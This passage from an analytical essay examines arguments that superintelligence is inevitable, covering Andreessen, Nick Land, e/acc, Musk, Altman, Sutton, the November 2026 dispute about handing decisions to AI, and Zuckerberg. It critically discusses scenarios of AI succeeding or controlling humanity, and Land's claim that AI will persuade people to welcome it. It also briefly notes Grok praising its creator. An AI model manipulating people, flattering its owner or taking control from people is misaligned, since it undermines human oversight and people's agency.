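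On a charitable reading, Andreessen is describing a tendency of markets to produce growth wherever governments let them, so people who want growth have to argue against government restrictions. Much of the text supports this reading. Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and says its purpose is to "ensure" that the spiral continues forever, which would be unnecessary if the spiral couldn't fail. He says AI can save lives "if we let it". Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined" and that everyone is responsible for it.

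The main evidence against this reading is the phrase "never ends", along with a remark that the spiral has continued despite "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". On balance, the charitable reading is right, and "never ends" expresses a hope as fact.

If the manifesto is read as accepting that people can block technological progress, it is weaker as proof that AI is unstoppable. People could then reasonably ask whether to block a particular technology, and Andreessen would have to answer on the merits of that technology instead of telling them that history has settled the matter.

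The nuclear case also shows that growth doesn't depend on any one invention. Andreessen says that opponents blocked nuclear power, and that by 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. By his account, the spiral kept rising for decades without a technology he considers essential. It could presumably keep rising without superintelligence too, or if superintelligence arrived fifty years later. Even if economic growth were inevitable, it wouldn't follow that advanced AI was.

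### Nick Land's version

Land expected the machine to eliminate people. In 1994, while teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick, he gave a talk there called "Meltdown", reprinted in his *Fanged Noumena*. It opens with the claim that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Land describes markets that "learn to manufacture intelligence" while politics "upgrades paranoia, and tries to get a grip". A page or two later, he writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

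Land's later essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains the mechanism more clearly. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land thinks commerce and industry are linked by positive feedback, because trade pays for factories and factories give traders more to sell, so growth accelerates out of control. In his account, the process has no aim beyond its own growth, and "mankind is its temporary host, not its master".

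Land also argues, separately from the replacement argument, that nobody will stop the process because deliberation takes time, and institutions have less time for it the faster things change. By the time the public starts to discuss the problem, he argues, "doing anything, at this point, would take too long". This is a serious argument about any technology that improves quickly, but governments can deliberate beforehand. A rule that halts training once a model reaches a certain level of capability requires years of debate in advance, but governments could then apply it with almost no further debate.

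Land has also acknowledged forces that slow acceleration. neonvagabond.xyz's *Re-accelerationism* reproduces a blog post in which he says that a "decelerator" has grown up beside industrial capitalism and gradually drains its momentum. He identifies it with progressive politics and its institutions. He leaves open whether the explosion will escape or has already "been trapped", and he calls escape "the guiding objective" of his faction. He faced much the same difficulty as Andreessen but was more open about it. The blogger thinks the decelerator is winning, and that Land's early confidence in a meltdown now resembles "just another secular religion".

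Andreessen lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and has called him his "favorite philosopher", according to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). Land treats any human benefit as a by-product, but Andreessen writes in the manifesto that the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that "It serves us." He says people will always be the masters of technology.

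Andreessen disagrees, arguing that sellers profit by pleasing buyers, and the buyers are people. As long as that is true, markets have to serve at least some people. That could change if AI systems ran companies that traded mostly with one another. Prices could keep falling and demand could keep growing while people held a shrinking share of the money. The loop Andreessen describes would still run, because none of its five steps requires the buyer to be human. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. That gives people something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee them a price they could live on.

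Land still holds his view. The New Yorker describes a party for him in San Francisco in early 2026, where many of the young guests said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The musician Grimes asked him whether machines could be turned towards human ends or would consume the universe. Land predicted that AI "will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

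### The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that advocates the fastest possible AI development and economic growth. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* welcomed accelerationism as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Andreessen lists Verdon's pseudonym first among his patron saints, followed by Bayeslord, the pseudonym of another e/acc writer.

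The movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, claims a basis in physics. Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, starts from free energy, which is energy that can do useful work, and entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of it and turn it into entropy. Physicists call this dissipative adaptation. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better. He gives life and intelligence as examples of this process. He describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and hasten the "technocapital singularity". He also says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to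 the biological substrate", which puts him closer to Land than to Andreessen.

Verdon takes the physics from Jeremy England, and *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, examines it in detail. England builds on a result by G. E. Crooks about reversibility. If a process produces an amount of entropy S, in suitable units, it is e^S times as likely as the same process in reverse, which is why billiard balls that have rolled to a stop never start rolling back. England then asks which of two end states, B or C, a system is more likely to reach from the same starting point. His answer has four terms:

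ln [P(B) / P(C)] = E + R + D + F

Each term measures an advantage of B over C. E is how much closer B is to thermal equilibrium, R is how much more easily the system can return from B, D is how much more energy the system dissipates on average on the way to B, and F is how much more consistently it does so across the possible routes. Verdon's argument is about D. If the other terms are equal, the state that dissipates more is more likely, but they are rarely equal. If D is 3 and the others add up to −5, the total is −2, so C is about seven times as likely as B even though B dissipates more.

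The other three terms contain nearly everything anyone would want to know, such as which chemical reactions are possible and how many steps they take. Nobody can calculate them for a planet. The LessWrong post finds no error in England's derivation but concludes that it predicts very little. Mercury, for example, receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. A patch of ground turns sunlight into heat about as thoroughly with a tree on it as without one.

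The same objection applies to technology. A data centre turns its electricity into heat, but so does an electric heater of the same power. A tendency to dissipate energy therefore isn't enough, alone, to make AI more likely than other uses of the same energy, still less AI built from a particular kind of chip.

Thermodynamics also cannot predict when superintelligence would arrive, because it gives the direction of a change but not its speed, which depends on the obstacles along the way. At room temperature and pressure, diamond tends to turn into graphite, but too slowly for anyone to notice. Someone could therefore accept everything Verdon says about entropy and still expect superintelligence to take ten thousand years.

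England's result also applies only to systems that receive energy from outside. As the post points out, a Petri dish and the Earth do, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole doesn't, so physics gives no support to a "will of the universe". Even a real natural tendency wouldn't oblige anyone to support it, since high infant mortality was natural too and people fought it. And if the tendency were a law like gravity, nobody would need to campaign for it.

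Beff Jezos also argues, without relying on entropy, that a market with many competing experiments adapts better than a plan, because central planners work with crude models of a society too complicated to predict. Andreessen makes a similar point, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek. This is a good argument against having the state run the AI industry in detail, but a weaker one against a limit or a ban. To cap the size of training runs, a government would mostly need to know where the chips are, which is far less than it would need to know to direct AI research.

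Mattie Colquhoun, who writes about accelerationism, dismissed the whole movement in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". That description fits Andreessen well but Verdon less well, because market optimists usually promise that people will be better off, while Verdon is content for intelligence to continue without humans.

### What the investors stand to gain

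In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen asked who would profit from regulating AI, a question that is equally fair to ask about leaving AI unregulated.

On 9 January 2026, Andreessen's partner Horowitz (2026) announced in *Why Are We Here?* that their firm had raised more than $15 billion. This included $6.75 billion for growing companies, $1.7 billion each for infrastructure and applications, $1.176 billion for "American Dynamism", $700 million for biology and health, and $3 billion for other ventures. Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026) described the infrastructure fund as an AI fund and the total as the firm's largest ever. Cooley's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026) put the amount raised for five earlier funds at $7.2 billion, about half the new total. Only part of the new money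 will go to AI, because some will go to crypto, medicine and defence.

Horowitz said the $15 billion was over 18 per cent of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reports a preliminary total of $66.1 billion for new US funds that year, which would put the share nearer 23 per cent. The firm presumably used a broader total. On either figure, few investors have more to gain from growth in technology.

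Andreessen also has interests in particular AI companies. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) shows his name on the firm's announcements of its investments in TypeSafe AI and Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. He sits on the boards of Meta and the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Venture & AI*. He therefore has a stake in start-ups and a duty to Meta, a frontier lab they might compete with.

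Venture firms take money from investors years before they can return any, and promising endless growth helps them raise it. On 1 January 2026, eight days before its fundraising announcement, Andreessen Horowitz reposted a 2023 podcast as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The timing may be a coincidence, but the firm clearly still stands by the text.

The firm's investment strategy doesn't assume that any one future is certain. The summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* says that venture portfolios "are designed to back multiple, conflicting outcomes at once". That is sensible, and more modest than the manifesto, because an investor who knew which future was coming would need to back only that one.

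Andreessen and Horowitz's efforts to influence government make sense only if policy can slow technology down. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to start-ups. In January 2026, Horowitz wrote that America would probably lose its technological lead "if we fail to push the policies of the country in the right direction". Their firm also spends money on elections, and Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House.

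A real argument for the firm's position is that regulation can protect the monopolies that Andreessen lists among his enemies. A rule that costs every company $1 million a year to obey is trivial for Meta but could bankrupt a start-up with ten employees. This is mainly a reason to exempt small companies, and only a weak argument against rules for the most capable models, which hardly any start-up could afford to train.

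Verdon has less money at stake, but his business is more closely tied to his theory. His company, Extropic, designs computing hardware for AI, and Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reports that it received $14.1 million in funding. In its announcement, Extropic said its approach "harnesses the power of out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics", the branch of physics from which Verdon derives the will of the universe. His *Notes* also recommend working directly on technology that moves intelligence onto non-biological hardware, which is close to what his company does. Extropic's chips may work even if the universe has no will, since a design can exploit the physics of heat and noise either way.

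### "AGI is already here"

On 6 April 2026 Andreessen posted on X that "AGI is already here". He repeated the claim to the podcaster Joe Rogan in an interview that his firm posted on 20 May as *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*. He told Rogan that AI had crossed the threshold about three months earlier, with models such as GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* quotes him calling them "as smart as a person".

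Analytics Drift's *Marc Andreessen Says AGI Is Already Here* responded to his claim by citing an old forecast about Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. In 2013 Andreessen said of it, "You put it on and you say yep, that's the future," and his firm helped set up a fund for Glass start-ups. Google discontinued the product in 2015. This is a fair warning about his enthusiasm, but it has little bearing on AGI, because in 2013 he was guessing what customers would want, while in 2026 he was describing models that anyone could try.

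The better objection is to the definition. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* noted that Andreessen gave a personal assessment without citing a scientific definition or any consensus. A model can match a person at conversation or writing code and still fail at much of what an ordinary employee does in a week. Andreessen was early by Suleyman's definition, which requires human-level performance at all tasks, but he may well have been right by a looser one.

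If Andreessen was right that AGI has arrived, its arrival is no longer a prediction. Few would dispute the remaining claim that people won't forget how to build it. How AGI will affect the economy is a much larger question, and Andreessen has been more cautious about it. In a podcast episode that his firm posted three days before he declared that AGI had arrived, he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change too soon. According to the firm's summary, his reason was "the messy reality of 8 billion people".

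In June Andreessen spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the summary in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he thinks many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. He treats these as obstacles for governments to remove, whereas Hoque, the critic of strong inevitability, had pointed to similar dependencies, including energy, regulation and customers, to show that people can still refuse an AI future.

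## Elon Musk and the claim that humans must merge with AI or be succeeded by it

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, thinks people are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, whereas Andreessen says they will always be the masters of technology. Musk gave this view in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), where he compared people alongside a far more intelligent AI to chimpanzees. He has warned about AI since at least 2014, and he helped to found two of the companies that build it. He has argued that people must merge with AI through brain implants, and he fears that AI may otherwise succeed them.

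### From warning to building

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* quotes a follow-up tweet in which he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but called that outcome "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. At MIT the same year, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", as Leaf recalls in *Elon Musk Fears A.I* (2017).

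Musk had already invested in AI by then. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying he put money into DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than for the return. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which he now describes as "a counterweight to Google". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The same year he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now SpaceX's AI division.

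By July 2026, Musk no longer believed he could stop AI. He told The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that he had been only one of about 500 people who signed the letter. He called AI's progress "inexorable" and said, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." He added that perhaps people shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all". He said he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

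The belief that AI will happen anyway doesn't explain this change by itself, because Musk already partly held it in 2014, when he was mostly watching. Since then he has responded to it by co-founding a nonprofit, asking for a pause and starting a company. His circumstances also changed. He fell out with OpenAI, which he accuses of turning a nonprofit he had funded into an $800 billion business, and AI became enormously valuable. He became more hopeful too, and at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 he said AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, according to Fortune (2025).

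Musk could consistently sign the letter and found xAI, since a person can want every lab to stop and still compete if they don't. But a pause would also have given a new company six months to catch up, so his signature is poor evidence of his motives.

Musk bases his claim that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" on his own experience. He told The Economist that by creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic's founders later split off, he had "really accelerated AI" without meaning to. But every case he describes involves somebody starting an AI lab, so his experience shows only that founding labs speeds up AI. If one new lab made that much difference in 2015, AI would have developed more slowly without it, which counts against the replacement argument for that period. The argument is stronger today because SpaceX is not the leader. Musk himself puts Anthropic first, and Anthropic would carry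 on if SpaceX withdrew.

In 2025 Musk put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Minton Beddoes later asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he replied. His answer supposes that he has no control over the risk, but he is one of the few people who decide whether to build advanced AI.

In August 2026, just after SpaceX bought the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion, Musk told its staff that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that it hardly matters who builds such an AI first if nobody can control it.

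In July, Musk said it would be vanity to think he could control a vastly smarter AI, but that developers could try to give it good values. He wants it to be curious and "maximally truth-seeking", and he expects such an AI to foster humanity. On this view, it matters who builds the AI first because the values the builder chooses may outlast the builder's control. This approach requires a reliable way to instil values and some assurance that they will survive each redesign. It also requires Musk to be a better choice of builder than his rivals. Landymore points out that Grok has called itself an incarnation of Hitler and has praised its creator to a suspicious degree.

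In his policy proposals, Musk also assumes that people can still affect what happens. He wants the leading labs, including Chinese ones, to test one another's new models for a week or two before release. If a developer ignored a danger, the American or Chinese government would limit the model's release. In September, about seven weeks after saying that he couldn't stop AI, he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. These positions are consistent if "inexorable" means only that superintelligence will arrive at some point, not that AI must keep advancing at its present speed.

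### His forecasts and his companies

Some of Musk's forecasts are too vague to check. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI's capability was growing "five or tenfold per year" and would certainly grow tenfold in 2024, as Fortune (2023) reported. He did not say how he was measuring capability.

In September 2025 Musk made a more specific prediction, saying that AI might be smarter than any single human at anything "as soon as next year". Axios listed the remark among the industry's utopian predictions. With 2026 nearly over, he was right about some fields but not all. In November, Anthropic achieved a breakthrough on what Axios called a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem. But EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun points to weaknesses in self-driving and robotics,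 and says that AI still fails at many routine tasks that children can do. Since Musk said only that AI "might" get this far, his prediction was a modest miss, and closer than many sceptics would have predicted.

Musk also said in 2025 that AI would probably be smarter than all humans by the 2030s. In July 2026 he expected it to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, so the date in this forecast has stayed roughly the same. The forecast is hard to test because it is unclear how anyone would add up human intelligence.

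Musk profits if investors believe him. SpaceX listed its shares in the summer of 2026. By late July it was worth $1.6 trillion, down from a peak of $2.6 trillion in the first days of trading, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Musk holds more than 80 per cent of the votes. Minton Beddoes told him that, judging by its prospectus, SpaceX seemed to expect the overwhelming share of its revenue to come from AI. Musk plans to put AI data centres in space, and Tesla is building humanoid robots. A valuation that can fall by $1 trillion in a few weeks depends heavily on what people expect. The Economist remarks that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

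Some of what Musk says does not help to sell shares. He thinks there is a "good chance" that Chinese companies will lead in AI at some point, and he told Minton Beddoes that money won't matter in 2036.

### The case for merging

Musk said he started Neuralink, which makes brain implants, because of the danger from AI. *Musk diving into minds while reaching for Mars* (2017) reported his March 2017 tweet that it was hard to find time for the company, but "existential risk is too high not to". A month later he said the aim was to "avoid AI becoming other", and Fortune (2017) took "other" to mean something like the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said outright that humans must merge with machines.

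His argument has four steps:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than unaided people, and nobody can prevent it.
2. People who are far less intelligent than AI will lose their influence over the future.
3. People already use machines to extend their minds, but they exchange information with them slowly, through fingers and screens.
4. A fast link to the brain would make AI part of people instead of a rival to them.

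The third step is weaker than it looks, because a faster link doesn't make the brain itself faster. Suppose a person spends 40 minutes of an hour-long task thinking and 20 minutes reading and typing. An instantaneous link would cut the task to 40 minutes, making the person one and a half times as fast. That would be useful, but it would hardly help anyone keep up with an AI a thousand times as fast. Keeping up would require an implant that did much of the thinking.

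Altman made a related case in *The Merge* in December 2017. He wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all "going to happen" unless people destroyed themselves first. He thought people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario", reasoning that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team".

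Altman later helped to start a company with the same name, Merge Labs, to compete with Neuralink, according to the technology blog pinishv. The company was seeking $250 million at a valuation of $850 million, with much of the money expected from OpenAI's ventures team. Altman did not plan to invest his own money or run the company day to day. Even so, if people come to think they need an implant to stay relevant, his project and Musk's would both gain customers.

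Altman wrote in the essay that the merger "probably cannot be stopped", but he also wanted worldwide coordination to make it go well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people usually describe the push beyond human limits both as a contest and as fate. Altman's two positions are consistent if people can choose how they merge but not whether they do.

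### Has the merger begun, and do people need it?

In 2017, Altman believed the merger had begun a few years earlier, because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. Hudson (2017) replied that he was fairly sure it hadn't started. Whether it has depends mostly on the definition of merging. Altman's is so broad that becoming close friends with a chatbot would count, and by that standard the merger has certainly begun. But people depended on clocks and newspapers for centuries without merging with them. Altman's own experience is also evidence against merging as a way to stay in charge, since he wrote that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and could only wistfully remember having an attention span.

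Altman argued that a deeper merger is likely because, as a general rule, scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. This rule provides no timeline, and it would apply equally to a reliable method of keeping AI under human control, which would make merging unnecessary.

Brain implants give better evidence, and some work well. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) reports that people with paralysis are testing implants that turn neural signals into cursor movements, control of a robotic arm and speech. Some use them at home, at speeds close to normal conversation. In September 2026 Neuralink showed a man with the nerve disease ALS speaking through an implant that turned the words he thought into sound. He was the third participant in its speech trial, according to *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink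 Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026).

All of these devices read signals from the brain. A merger would also require sending signals into it. According to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman considers this the biggest problem in brain technology. Neuralink wants to do a simple version of it with Blindsight, which sends images from a camera to an implant that stimulates the visual cortex, so that a blind person sees points of light. In June 2025 Musk said the first implants would come within six to twelve months. By October 2026 Neuralink had announced none, and on 3 December Musk called the first one imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

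Neuralink is trying to give patients abilities that most people already have, so its success with speech is weak evidence that an implant could make a healthy person think faster.

Musk's forecast for AI also leaves little time for his remedy. If AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence in 2031, surgeons would have to operate on 1.6 billion people a year to connect everyone by then. Connecting one person in a hundred would take 16 million operations a year. AI-controlled robots could perhaps do the surgery, but people would then already have to trust the AI they were trying to keep up with.

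The claim that merging is the only way to stay relevant is the hardest to defend. Altman's argument about two species assumes that AI will want to dominate. If it doesn't, people have much less reason to merge with it. But an AI that wants to dominate and is far more capable than people has little reason to accept them as slow partners. Hudson noted that Altman assumed the machines "will want to bring us with them". People could avoid this problem by merging before AI surpasses them, but implants would need to improve much faster than they have so far.

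People could avoid both merging with AI and being succeeded by it if AI were limited or kept as a tool. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that limits would work without unprecedented surveillance and coercion. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he called the fusion of people and machines one of the breakthroughs people will need to keep their grasp on the world. Altman now wants limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. On 1 May 2026 he also tweeted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this statement with his 2017 essay.

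A merger might also fail to save the people who undergo it, because some forms of merging could gradually replace them with successors. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Ray Kurzweil says that machines are a way of "expanding who we are". The philosopher Susan Schneider answers that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you".

### Succession

Musk no longer sounds as troubled by succession as he did in 2014. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that he posted on 2 April 2025 that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader". This time he didn't say he hoped otherwise. When Minton Beddoes reminded him of his old warning that people would at best be like pet Labradors, he answered, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures."

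Musk has often said that he co-founded OpenAI partly because of a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. By his account, Page was untroubled by machines replacing people and called Musk a "speciesist", someone unfairly biased towards their own species, for objecting. The story comes mainly from Musk, who competes with Google. Even if Page did say this, the charge is a poor answer to Musk's objection. Someone could believe that a conscious machine's interests count as much as a person's and still object to machines displacing people, just as someone who believes that all nations are equal can object to an invasion.

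Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, has given the clearest argument for succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
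3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton calls all four "clear and sure to happen", but small doubts about each add up. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. Progress in AI strongly supports the second and third. The first is true but may not matter much, because people can agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Like Altman's case against stopping AI, Sutton's argument is stronger over several centuries than over a few decades.

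The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely connected, and the best mathematicians rarely govern countries. The gap in intelligence between species is much wider, as Musk's comparison with chimpanzees illustrates, but chimpanzees didn't design people or choose what people would want. Sutton's conclusion also covers succession by "augmented humans" as well as by AI, so it would be satisfied if people with implants remained in charge.

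Patel accepted all four premises but doubted that people should welcome the result. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, Sutton writes that people can see AI as "the inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But being inevitable doesn't make something worth embracing. If a flood is certain, a town has a reason to move its people to higher ground, but no reason to welcome the flood.

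In the interview, Sutton gave three reasons for welcoming succession. He said that designing a mind would complete humanity's long effort to understand itself. It would also begin a new stage of the universe, in which minds design other minds that they understand, instead of copying themselves as plants and animals do. He also said the world is in a bad state, so people should be open to change.

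These are real reasons, but they support only some kinds of succession. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik revolution was also a change, and that Russians who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what would replace him. He also said that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of humans if they expected it to be Nazis. Sutton admits that the outcomes range from good to bad, so he can recommend only a good version of succession. Patel proposed giving AI sound values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values, and warned against a "feeling of entitlement" to a good future.

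Sutton then conceded that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people" and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his four-part argument, because an inevitable succession would happen even to people who refuse it. If consent matters as much as he says, he has a strong reason to hope that the argument is wrong.

Sutton has less money at stake than Musk, but he has an interest in his own ideas succeeding. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he presents his AI research plan, Oak. In his abstract, he predicts that AI will come to rely on learning from experience, which he has spent his career studying.

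### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees, like Sutton, combine a prediction with a recommendation. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, these employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Their standard example is the self-driving car, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that it is safer than a human driver.

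Mills also listed public remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that where lives and safety are at stake, people will really want to "turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He has also said that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where AI would make better decisions.

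Rival executives had already objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman warned against giving up control willingly, while Wang feared that AI systems that build their own successors could outpace people's ability to steer them. Musk endorsed Wang's warning, according to EconoTimes, though four months earlier he had thought it unlikely that people would stay in control.

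Amodei replied the same day. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed leaving the governing of a society to AI, but said that giving it more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

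The claim about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed people, so outsiders can't check it. Amodei's own remarks are public, and most of them fit his distinction. An elected legislature could still decide where to let AI make safety-critical decisions. The economy he imagined in 2024 fits less well, since deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. But he presented that economy as only one possibility, and said the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks in his reply.

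The self-driving car is a good argument for delegating some tasks to AI because nearly everyone agrees on the goal, which is fewer deaths. Most political decisions are partly about which goals to pursue. Statistics can show that an AI predicts the effects of a tax better than a finance ministry does, but not whether the rich should pay more. So people can reasonably keep a decision that an AI would make more skilfully.

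All the companies involved had commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares dipped below their listing-day price on the day Amodei replied. Its rivals gain if customers and politicians see them as the defenders of human control. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei's complaint about slogans. Suleyman can point to Microsoft's draft code, which would forbid its models to resist interruption or shutdown.

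A working off switch would let people take back a task they had delegated to AI, but only if they could still do it themselves. If a hospital replaces its surgeons with AI and trains no new ones for twenty years, it can still switch the AI off, but it will have no one left who can perform surgery.

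## Mark Zuckerberg's essays on superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and runs its parent company, Meta, has responded to the fear that AI will take control away from people by proposing to give everyone their own superintelligence. He made this proposal in a letter of about 600 words in July 2025 and in an essay more than ten times as long in August 2026. He presents superintelligence as a prospect in the letter but takes its arrival for granted in the essay.

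### From "in sight" to a settled matter

Meta published Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. At the time, according to VentureBeat, the company was offering some researchers at rival firms hundreds of millions of dollars to join it. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, and that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He said it was "an open question" what people would direct superintelligence towards. He wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether it became a tool for individuals or a force for "replacing large swaths of society".

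A year later, in a Wall Street Journal column on 28 July 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that the defining question of the age "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", as Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports. Meta was already running a publicity campaign on the same theme. Its video ad included the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers", according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026).

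Meta published the long version, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. It doesn't mention the question the column set aside. Zuckerberg writes that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", and that the defining questions are who will have access to it and what it will be for.

Zuckerberg offers almost no evidence in the essay for his forecast of "the next few years", though it is reasonable after the progress of 2026. He assumes superintelligence will arrive and never argues that nobody could prevent it. He barely defines it, beyond saying that it exceeds human capacity. The consultant Daly objects in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that this lets Meta count any new feature as progress and leave whatever its models can't do to a future version.

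### The case for spreading it widely

Zuckerberg's main argument is about safety, and it has four steps:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence can be good to everyone.
2. If a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off.
3. People with competing interests check one another when power is balanced between them.
4. The safest course is therefore to give superintelligence to everyone.

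Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about computer security. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into nearly anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the flaws in their own systems.

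The lawyer example is well chosen because opposing lawyers can answer each other and a judge decides between them. Computer security is also a fairly good example, since a model that can find a flaw can often help to fix it. Biology is a much harder case. Suppose one person in a hundred million would use a superintelligence to start an epidemic. If Meta gave one to each of the 3.6 billion people who use its apps every day, 36 of them would use it that way, and the good intentions of the rest would not undo the harm. Zuckerberg says this risk calls for "additional humility". He proposes controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. He also says developers should adjust if harmful examples emerge, but the first example could be an epidemic, and adjusting then could be too late.

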